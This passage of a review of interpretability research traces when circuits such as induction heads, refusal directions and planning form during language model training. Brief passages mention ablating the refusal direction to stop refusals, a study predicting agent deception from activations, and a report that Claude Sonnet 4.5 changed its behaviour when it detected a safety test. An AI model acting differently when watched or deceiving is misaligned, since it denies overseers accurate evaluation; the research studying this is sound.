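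In some of the newest work, researchers try to make circuits form sooner instead of only measuring when they form. In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), researchers chose the text for the first part of training to speed up the formation of a particular circuit. The model still predicted held-out text better after ordinary training continued to 100 billion tokens.

### Refusal, deception, planning and reasoning

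Most of the circuits in the table serve grammar, copying or recall. Researchers have done much less work on the behaviours that matter most for safety, though they have studied some of them.

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. To study refusal, researchers usually take the model's average residual stream activity on requests it refuses and subtract the average on requests it accepts. Removing the resulting direction can stop the model from refusing.

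Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked for the origin of the refusal direction in OLMo 3 7B. The model had a weak version of it before post-training. The cosine between that version and the final direction was 0.155, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Unrelated directions would rarely exceed 0.07. By contrast, at step 1,000 of pretraining, the directions that separate moral from neutral text already had a cosine of 0.87 with their form at the end of pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training builds refusal largely from scratch.

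The early direction did not move closer to the final one at any of 13 pretraining checkpoints. But all 13 come from the last stage of pretraining, which makes up less than 1% of the pretraining steps in the OLMo 3 checkpoints that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists. The chat format could also explain part of the difference, because the final direction is defined at a formatting token that a base model is unlikely to have learned.

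*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) dates the change to supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The OLMo base model hardly refused anything, but the checkpoint after this stage refused nearly all the harmful prompts and already had a working refusal direction. Without a checkpoint from within the stage, the change can't be dated more precisely.

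These studies follow a direction, not the components that produce it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) examined components in small models that first learned copying tasks and then learned to refuse one of them. Refusal used the components that had mattered most for copying. This doesn't contradict Reblitz-Richardson, because components that formed earlier can write a new direction. Nobody has shown which heads and MLP blocks write the refusal direction in OLMo, or when they began to.

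Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) followed whole circuits through post-training in *Thinking Sparks!*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on mathematics problems and searched for its circuit every 100 steps. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, about half of the new heads had joined the circuit by step 100, and most of them stayed. Under reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, heads joined and left as the reward rose and fell, and few remained at the end.

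It is less clear that these are new reasoning heads. The search used each model's own style of answer as the normal input and the other model's style as the altered one, so a head could look new because the input had changed. Removing such heads from two other reasoning models also gave mixed results. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam with 30 questions, the smaller model's score fell from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one question, while the larger model's score rose from 40% to 53.3%.

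No study appears to have followed deception through training checkpoints. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) uses an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether it will deceive, and examines how that signal develops, but only within a single run of a fully trained model.

Similarly, nobody has determined when planning forms during training. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that some models represent a word such as "accountant" before they reach it, which leads them to write "an" instead of "a". They compared finished Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that planning increased with size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also compares finished models, with up to 70 billion parameters. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a date. It found planning in Gemma 2 2B both with and without instruction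 tuning, so the ability must have formed during pretraining.

Researchers have followed multi-step reasoning mostly in models they trained for the purpose. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025), Guo, Zhu and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to combine two premises while ignoring irrelevant ones. Its accuracy stayed at chance for a long time, then suddenly rose to 100%. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), the circuits for the first, second and third steps of a chain all appeared at around training step 17,000. When the researchers started with one-step questions and added longer ones later, each circuit built on the one before.

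*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, uses such experiments to suggest that models acquire this ability suddenly. Ordinary pretraining might be different, since the order in which circuits formed in the experiments depended on how the researchers arranged the questions. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested checkpoints from ordinary pretraining for the ability to repeat a given token, which is simpler and may help with two-step questions. That test measures behaviour and doesn't identify a circuit.

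### Circuits that researchers can describe and score

Researchers worked out most of the table's circuits in a finished model before anyone looked for them at earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual way to measure how a mechanism grows. The multigram circuit is the main exception, because researchers discovered it by noticing changes during training. Otherwise, how many circuits researchers can trace back through training depends on how many they already understand.

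One reason so few circuits have been followed through training is that circuits are hard to explain. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model lead to its output, are among the most advanced tools for this purpose. According to Kendiukhov, they gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts examined. The importance of this difficulty is well documented but may be declining, because automated searches can now find a circuit at each checkpoint without a description of what its parts do.

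The lack of scores that are easy to compute probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect. Previous-token heads and sink heads are among the most studied components, and a researcher can recognise both from where they attend. Xu's score works for any head with a known target position, but nobody knows which position a head involved in deception should attend to. However, researchers may instead study previous-token heads because induction heads depend on them.

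### Models too small for the task

Pythia 1.4B never learned Gao and Gao's labelling task, so they couldn't follow the circuit there. Even larger models fail at some other tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested what may be the simplest two-step question. The model reads the birth years of three people and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then must give a birth year. Guessing is right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

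None of the 24 studies examined a circuit in a model with more than about 7 billion parameters. Model size is a documented obstacle to studying two-step questions, because models this small may have no working circuit to follow. It explains the lack of work on planning less well, because Gemma 2 2B already plans on some coding tasks. Researchers could run the same tasks on OLMo 3 7B, which has public checkpoints, to find out whether it has any planning to trace.

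### Which checkpoints are public

Public checkpoints start at very different points in training:

| Model | Earliest checkpoint used or announced |
|---|---|
| Pythia | Random weights |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | Random weights |
| OLMo 3 | Random weights |
| BLOOM 1.7B | Step 1,000 |
| OLMo 1B | Step 1,000, about 2 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 7B | Step 1,000, about 4 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens |

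A model's first public checkpoint can come too late to show when a circuit formed, as with OLMoE's induction heads. But a lack of checkpoints can't be the main reason there are so few studies, because Pythia's have been public since 2023. Fifteen of the 24 studies use checkpoints from Pythia or OLMo. The limited supply of public checkpoints therefore better explains why most of the evidence comes from these two families than why there is so little evidence about either.

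The wider field has also studied few types of model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the vast majority of research has covered only image classifiers, BERT-like text models and GPT-like text models.

Developers release fewer checkpoints from post-training than from pretraining. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used all seven released checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. OLMo 3 partly solves this problem because its checkpoints cover both the start of pretraining and post-training. Reblitz-Richardson used both kinds, but none of the 24 circuit studies did.

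The leading laboratories probably release no checkpoints of their main models, as researchers often say, but the evidence here is indirect. Barez and colleagues call training checkpoints difficult to obtain, and none of the 24 studies uses any from the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Releasing a finished model's weights does not reveal its training history. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models but, as Barez and colleagues point out, has not fully disclosed the training methods that make them hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. The laboratories can study checkpoints internally, as Anthropic did for induction heads, so they may know more than they have published.

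### What it costs to look again

In the essay *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model at several checkpoints, and says this adds very little overhead. That holds for an automatic score, which needs only a few more runs of the model, but not for a circuit that a person has to work out by hand at each checkpoint.

The evidence on cost is strongest for new training runs. Barez and colleagues report that researchers seldom run controlled experiments on pretraining data at realistic scales because they are expensive. In one exception, O'Brien and colleagues trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Repeating a training run with a new seed is also expensive, which is why most formation dates come from a single run. Barez and colleagues also rate the scalability of developmental interpretability, in its narrower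 sense, as low.

The compute and labor required may have limited studies of existing checkpoints, but this is mostly a guess. Li and Subramani used 500 examples per task in their checkpoint analysis, down from 1,000 in their main experiments, perhaps to save compute. But these demands hardly explain why Yin and Steinhardt, who had automated their scores, tested eight of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Once a score exists, testing a few more checkpoints around the date of interest would take little extra compute or labor and would narrow that date considerably.

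### The habit of studying finished models

Researchers may also follow few circuits because most of them study finished models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most mechanistic interpretability describes what such a model computes, often from one checkpoint, and neglects why it developed that way. They attribute this to companies' need to explain their products' outputs and to anxiety about advanced AI.

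Two broader reviews support the description. Barez and colleagues write that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. Sharkey and colleagues say that predicting new abilities will require research on how mechanisms change during learning. Biderman is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is not independent. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on the subject full time, and few of the 12 outputs it lists follow circuits.

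It is less certain that companies and anxiety explain the habit. Biderman and colleagues document it, but they infer its causes without presenting a survey of researchers or any funding data.

Saphra's earlier essay argues against studying only fully trained models, comparing the habit to biology before Darwin. People once thought that a small bird fed a cuckoo's chick out of hospitality, which was hard to reject without knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved. Researchers can misread a component of a neural network in the same way, because it may be a vestige of early training, a side effect that never had a use, or something that mattered only because another part needed it to form.

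Checkpoints helped in one of Saphra's own projects. Her coauthors trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the classifiers fell into clusters, which handled new examples differently. It was unclear from the finished models whether the clusters had learned different strategies or one was just at an earlier stage of the same path. At later checkpoints, the models at the centre of each cluster became more strongly connected to it, so they were not moving towards the other.

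Testing a method on even one extra checkpoint can reveal flaws that researchers would miss if they looked only at the finished model. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, and maps that highlight the important parts of an input, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Chang and Bergen had the same problem when their search found a bigram predictor in random layers. A method that finds a circuit before training has begun needs a better control.

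### The case for studying only the finished model

Someone who wants to know what a model does now may not need its history. Saphra accepts that a finished model is enough to establish simple facts, such as which neurons respond to a given property. Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm for one task stayed the same while the model's heads changed. When that happens, the last checkpoint may also be enough to work out the algorithm.

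Safety researchers also focus on finished models because their work is urgent. Barez and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, changed its behaviour when it detected signs of a safety test. Researchers found a direction in its activity that suppressed this awareness, so they could test the model more realistically. They didn't need to know when the awareness had formed. Finished models are already hard to understand, and each checkpoint adds another network to explain.

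Biderman and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the stability result. If an algorithm persists while its heads come and go, an explanation that names particular heads describes details that happen to hold at one checkpoint. Researchers learned this only because they looked at many checkpoints. The argument is good, but it justifies checking each kind of circuit a few times, not following every circuit closely. Even that is far from done, because only one task has been checked.

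Their reply on urgency is weaker. They agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that repeated failures, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, result directly from patching models after training. They don't demonstrate this. To do so, they would need to compare two similar models, one patched after training and one whose developers had used knowledge of how its behaviour forms to redesign its training, and show that the second is harder to manipulate.

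The closest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. The resulting models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. This is a strong argument for acting during training, but it gives little reason to track circuits, because the researchers chose what to remove by its subject and didn't need to know when any circuit forms.

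Knowing when a circuit forms would be more useful for safety if it let researchers predict an ability before it appeared. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Until someone makes a successful prediction during a training run, people with urgent safety problems can reasonably work on finished models first.

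## What might set the date at which a circuit forms

The table lists the main formation dates in billions of training tokens. "By" means the circuit was already present at the first checkpoint tested.

| Circuit or component | Model | Test | Date | Rise | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Pythia 14M–160M | Attention pattern | 1.5–2.5 | Abrupt | Chen, Luo and Pan |
| Induction heads | Pythia 14M–160M | Attention pattern | 1.7–4.2 | Abrupt | Chen, Luo and Pan |
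| Successor heads | Pythia 70M–2.8B | Output weights | About 2 | Unclear | Tigges and colleagues |
| Name-mover heads | Pythia up to 2.8B | Output weights | 2–8 | Unclear | Tigges and colleagues |
| Subject-verb agreement | Pythia 410M and 1B | Accuracy | 1.1–4.2 | Abrupt, but the circuit then shrinks gradually | Yao and colleagues |
| Heads linking grammatically related words | BERT | Attention pattern | 2.6–3.9 | Abrupt | Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues |
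| First sink heads | Pythia 1B | Attention pattern | 1.1–6.3 | Gradual | Xu |
| First sink heads | OLMo 1B | Attention pattern | 52–117 | Unclear | Xu |
| Function-vector heads | Pythia 70M–6.9B | Patching | About 34 | Gradual | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Link between German neuron and phrases | Pythia 70M | Ablation | From about 42 | Gradual | Quirke and colleagues |
| Arithmetic heuristics | Pythia 6.9B | Neuron activity | By 48 | Gradual afterwards | Nikankin and colleagues |
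| Retrieval heads | OLMo-2 7B | Attention pattern | By 84 | Unknown | Bayram |
| Recall of facts about places / people | OLMo 7B | 80% accuracy | 104 / 293 | Gradual | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Withholding a label | OLMo-2 7B | Behaviour | By 42 | Unknown | Gao and Gao |
| Withholding a label | OLMo-2 1B | Behaviour | 315–839 | Unclear | Gao and Gao |

In the first two rows, the range shows when the rise ended across four model sizes. For agreement, sinks and withholding, the range runs from the last checkpoint that failed the test to the first that passed. The table omits the semantic-role circuits because their earliest dates come before the model could do the task.

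The Pythia dates are the easiest to compare, since all Pythia models process the same number of tokens per step and train on nearly the same text. Most of the early Pythia dates are too close together to put in order. Function-vector heads appear so much later that checkpoint spacing can't explain the gap, although their score also depends on later layers. Differences between Pythia and OLMo are weak evidence about causes, since the families differ in several ways at once.

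### Common skills first

One explanation is that models learn common skills before rare ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. They assume that the $k$-th most useful quantum helps with a share $p_k$ of predictions that follows a power law. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to this share, then

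$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad t_k = T\,k^{\alpha+1}$$

where $T$ is the time the first quantum takes. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value in their toy experiments, the 10th quantum takes 25 times as long as the first and the 100th about 630 times as long.

The toy experiments had 500 tasks. In each task, a network had to decide whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Some tasks were much more common than others, and the networks learned them roughly from most to least common. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

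The formula for $t_k$ doesn't include model size. A small model may lack room for rare quanta, but it should learn the common ones as soon as a large model does. Tigges and colleagues suggest that this explains why circuits form at similar dates across Pythia sizes. This explanation fits their widely spaced checkpoints better than the more precise dates from Chen, Luo and Pan, who found that induction heads finished forming earlier in the larger models. These models saw the same text in the same order, so the frequency of skills can't explain the difference.

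The explanation is also hard to test, because nobody has measured how often a successor head or a name-mover head would be useful in Pythia's training text. Without such a count, one can explain any early circuit by saying that it is needed often. Factual recall allows a rough check. The names in the facts about people were about 46 times rarer than those in the location-based facts, but the model needed only 2.8 times as many tokens to learn the facts about people. If time were strictly proportional to rarity, it would have needed nearly 5 trillion tokens. The two groups differ in other ways, and all facts share some of the recall machinery, so this is weak evidence against strict proportionality, though it does support the general idea that models learn common things first.

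*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the formula. The quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. The paper instead proposes a "domino" model, in which a skill can start forming when an earlier one is complete.

### Parts before the circuits that use them

Dependence between parts could also set the order in which they form. A head that uses information from another head has little to work on until that other head exists. This predicts an order but not dates. In all four small Pythia models, previous-token heads finished forming before induction heads, as predicted. In Muşat and colleagues' simplified model, however, the part that acts first in the finished induction circuit was the last to form.

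The broadest test, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), tracked abilities rather than circuits. It followed 91 tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order in which tasks reached 80% accuracy was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Of the 91 tasks, 38 combine simpler ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then to "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task reached 80% no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it did so before one component, and in three before both.

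This is weaker evidence for dependence than it appears. If a model does each of two steps correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets both right 81% of the time. The combined task then only just passes the threshold, while its components are well above it. The combined task would therefore tend to pass later even if learning one step didn't help with the other. Ties also count in favour of the hypothesis, and widely spaced checkpoints produce many ties.

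The order in which models learned tasks was also much less similar across models when Liu and colleagues dated each task by when a model reached a fixed share of its own best score. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach a share of its own low maximum without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the evidence for a common order then applies only when tasks are dated by a fixed level of accuracy.

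### Frequency and difficulty together

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and dependence in one formula. Let $p$ be the share of examples that need a skill, $s$ the average progress those examples contribute, and $d$ the total progress required. With learning rate $\eta$, each training step makes progress of about $\eta p s$, so the time to learn the skill is

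$$t \approx \frac{d}{\eta\,p\,s} \propto \frac{\kappa}{p}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d}{s}$$

The conditional complexity $\kappa$ is the skill's difficulty given what the model can already do, so it falls when the model learns a useful part of the skill.

Networks trained on 64 toy tasks of equal difficulty tended to learn the more common ones first (rank correlation −0.80). Minniti and colleagues then made pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task could be computed from the answer to a "parent" task. When child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions, the networks learned the parent tasks first. When child questions were five times as common, the networks learned most of the child tasks first, apparently by computing the answers directly instead of from the parent tasks' answers.

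These networks may therefore learn a skill without the part that would have made it easier, if the skill is useful enough on the training data. The same could happen in a language model, but nobody has measured $\kappa$ for any language model circuit. Until someone does, one can make the formula fit any date after the fact by choosing a suitable difficulty. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models are usually trained with methods that rescale each update.

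### A formula for induction heads

Induction heads are the only component in the table with a formula that predicts when it forms from the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context length $C$ (tokens per sequence). They approximated each model's prefix-matching curve with three straight lines and took the first bend, where the score begins to rise, as the formation date.

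With six Pythia models included, they had 35 models in which the heads formed. The best fit for the number of updates $U$ was

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying by the $B \times C$ tokens in each update gives the date in tokens:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Pythia uses batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, so

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{13.0 \times 113} \approx 391, \qquad N \approx 391 \times 2{,}097{,}152 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion}$$

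This agrees with the scores in Pythia 1B, where a strong induction head had appeared by 2.1 billion tokens. The dates in the table are later because they mark the end of the rise.

Pythia was part of the fit, so the agreement is not an independent test. The reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens also overstates the formula's accuracy. Both quantities include $B \times C$, which varied from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate even if the formula predicted the number of updates poorly. Fitting the formula to 80% of the models and predicting the rest is a fairer test, and in that test the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

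According to the formula, neither tokens nor updates alone determine the date. The difference would show in a Pythia run with a batch size of 256 instead of 1,024:

| What sets the date | Updates before the rise | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates alone | 391 | 0.20 |
| Both, as in the formula | 652 | 0.34 |
| Tokens alone | 1,563 | 0.82 |

The real result may be closer to the first row, because the effect of batch size seems to level off. With 1,024-token sequences and three seeds per setting, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced the average onset from about 970 updates to 810. That is a factor of 1.2, whereas the formula predicts 1.7.

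The formula also implies that induction heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer. Muşat and colleagues derived the opposite for their synthetic task, and Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic study. In ordinary text, a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repetitions to learn from, whereas in a synthetic recall task it may only add irrelevant items to search through.

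### Repetition affects the rise more than its start

Aoyama and colleagues tested whether more repetitive text makes induction heads, which predict repetitions, form earlier. They varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated word pair, while keeping the batch size and context length fixed. More repetition made the score rise faster, but its effect on when the rise began was not statistically significant.

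This seems to conflict with the finding by Chen, Luo and Pan that leaving out influential, mostly repetitive text delays induction heads. Both can be right if leaving out that text makes the score rise more slowly but doesn't change when it starts to rise, since the score would then reach any given level later. In that case, whether repetition changes the formation date depends on whether the date is defined as when the rise starts or when the score passes a threshold.

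The result is harder to reconcile with a strict frequency explanation, under which the heads should start forming earlier if they help predict the text more often. However, the range of repetition rates was limited, since no induction heads formed when only 30% of passages had a repeated pair. A moderate shift in when the heads start forming could have gone unnoticed.

Repetition matters more for whether the heads form at all. In 60 models trained on artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues varied two quantities. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. The fitted boundary between models with and without induction heads is

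$$P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

If half of the tokens are repeats, about 20% of those repeats must have the same continuation as before for the circuit to form. If only a tenth are repeats, about 37% of them must. Reliable continuations matter more than frequent repeats, so the number of repeated word pairs alone does not determine whether the circuit forms. A model may gain little from looking back at an earlier occurrence if what followed it is a poor guide to what comes next.

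No comparable formula exists for the date at which any other circuit forms. Aoyama and colleagues mention earlier evidence that batch size has a similar effect on the heads that link grammatically related words, but they leave open whether the same relationship holds for those heads. The formula probably couldn't explain why sinks appeared so much later in OLMo 1B than in Pythia 1B. Both models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, and if sinks followed the formula, splitting those tokens into half as many sequences of twice the length would change the date by only about 16%.

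### Simple statistics before complex ones

Models also learn simple patterns before complex ones. Early in training, their predictions follow the frequencies of single words, and later they follow the frequencies of longer sequences. Induction heads fit this order, since they appear after models have learned common word pairs.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reports the same order of learning in Mamba and RWKV, which lack transformer-style attention heads. The researchers trained models of all three types on the same text in the same sequence, for about 2.1 billion tokens. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93. The early order therefore can't depend on how attention heads form, and probably comes from the text and the task of predicting it.

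Simplicity is hard to separate from frequency, however. Word pairs are simpler than five-word sequences, but any particular pair is also more common than the longer sequences that contain it. Ge and colleagues also found only a weak link between an individual feature's complexity and when it forms.

### A theory of the stages

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, November 2026) gives a theory for an artificial language that makes more precise the idea that models learn simple patterns first. Parley trained transformers on sentences from a random grammar with three levels of rules. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the level below, and the lowest level contains the visible tokens. The models had to predict the last token of each sentence.

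The loss falls in steps, and Parley derives the height of the early plateaus. Let $v$ be the number of symbols at each level and $f$ the share of possible combinations that the rules can produce. If every symbol splits into three, the two tokens before the last one leave about $vf$ possibilities. If symbols can split into two or three, the model can't tell from these tokens alone whether all three belong together, which adds to the loss:

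$$L_{\text{fixed}} \approx \ln(vf), \qquad L_{\text{varying}} \approx \ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2$$

In the experiments, $v = 8$ and $f = 1/4$, so the two values are 0.69 and 1.21 nats. When a model is trained on varying sentences, its loss first levels off near 1.21. The loss then falls to about 0.69 as the model learns to recognise the group of tokens before the last one, which shows how the sentence is divided. Later drops come when the model can use the second and third levels of the grammar.

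Parley checked this account with simple classifiers trained to predict the hidden symbols from the model's activity. The classifiers could recover each symbol starting at the stage that needs it. The checkpoints representing the four stages came from steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152, so the later stages took far longer than the first.

The theory predicts the height of the plateaus but not how long they last. Parley leaves open how many examples each stage needs. A researcher could use the loss to identify a model's current stage, but not to predict when the next will begin.

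The grammar also leaves out much of what could set the dates at which circuits form in a model trained on real language. Its levels are strictly separate, its rules are random, and the alternative rules for a symbol are equally likely within each type. The models are trained only on the last token of each sentence. But every sentence requires all three levels, so the order of the stages doesn't come from some sentences needing only the simple rules. Dependence and simplicity predict the same order here, because the model has to identify the lower-level symbols to work out the higher ones.

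### Architecture and training settings

In Parley's experiments, transformers with three layers never reached the final stage, while those with six and twelve layers learned at almost the same rate. Tigges and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, where models beyond a certain size learned each task no faster. A model may need enough capacity to form a circuit, with other factors setting the date once it has that capacity.

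Pythia may be a poor guide to other architectures, though. *Architecture, Not Scale* compared fully trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models and found that circuits were much more concentrated in Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values. The study did not track when circuits formed, and the two families differ in other ways. But if grouped-query attention changes how many components share a task, it could also change when circuits form.

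The learning rate matters for some components, such as the sinks in Gu and colleagues' small models and the output matrix in He and colleagues' models. For the later circuits in the table, no one has compared runs that differ only in the learning-rate schedule.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To test whether model size changes the date, researchers could train several Pythia sizes on the same text, save a checkpoint every 100 steps up to 10 billion tokens, and record when each score begins to rise and when it levels off. Aoyama and colleagues found no clear effect of size on when induction heads start to form, whereas Chen, Luo and Pan found that the rise ended earlier in larger models. If both results hold, size mainly changes how fast the heads form. The two OLMo-2 models differed so much on withholding a label that it needs a separate comparison, with larger models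 and much longer runs.

**What makes a rise abrupt?** More closely spaced checkpoints can show whether a rise is abrupt, but not why. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the loss on a token falls abruptly if the prediction depends on one quantum, and gradually if it depends on many. They based this on a comparison of models of different sizes, in which the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. One could use ablation to find tokens that depend on one known circuit and tokens that depend on several, then compare how their loss falls during training. If the loss fell as gradually for the first group as for the second, that would be evidence against the explanation.

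The experiment by Minniti and colleagues could be adapted to language models by weighting some kinds of text more heavily in the loss. Successor heads and name-mover heads don't obviously depend on each other, so if frequency determines which forms first, giving more weight to text where one type is useful should make that type form earlier. If induction heads never form before previous-token heads, however much weight repeated text gets, then dependence is the better explanation for the order of that pair.

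Function-vector heads are a good test case for why some circuits form late. Starting from a Pythia checkpoint at about 4 billion tokens, researchers could train one copy on more text that contains lists of examples, one with a different learning-rate schedule, and one as before. In a fourth copy, they could suppress the induction heads, a test that Yin and Steinhardt left to future work. If only the extra lists made function-vector heads form earlier, that would suggest the date depends on how often such lists appear in the training data. Function-vector heads would seem to depend on induction heads if they failed to form without them. More than one change could affect the date, so researchers would also need to compare how far each one shifts it.

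**Can anyone predict when a circuit will form before a run starts?** Liu and colleagues predicted how accuracy on combined tasks developed during training, explaining about 68% to 84% of the variation depending on the model. They used the curves of other tasks from the same run, so this was not a forecast. The Pythia run with a batch size of 256 would test the induction formula if researchers published the prediction first, and a small model would need only about a billion tokens. Researchers could also look for a formula for previous-token heads by scoring those heads in the 29 models that Aoyama and colleagues trained and used in their fit. They would fit the formula to some of the settings and predict the rest. Studying circuits that form after a billion tokens would require new runs.
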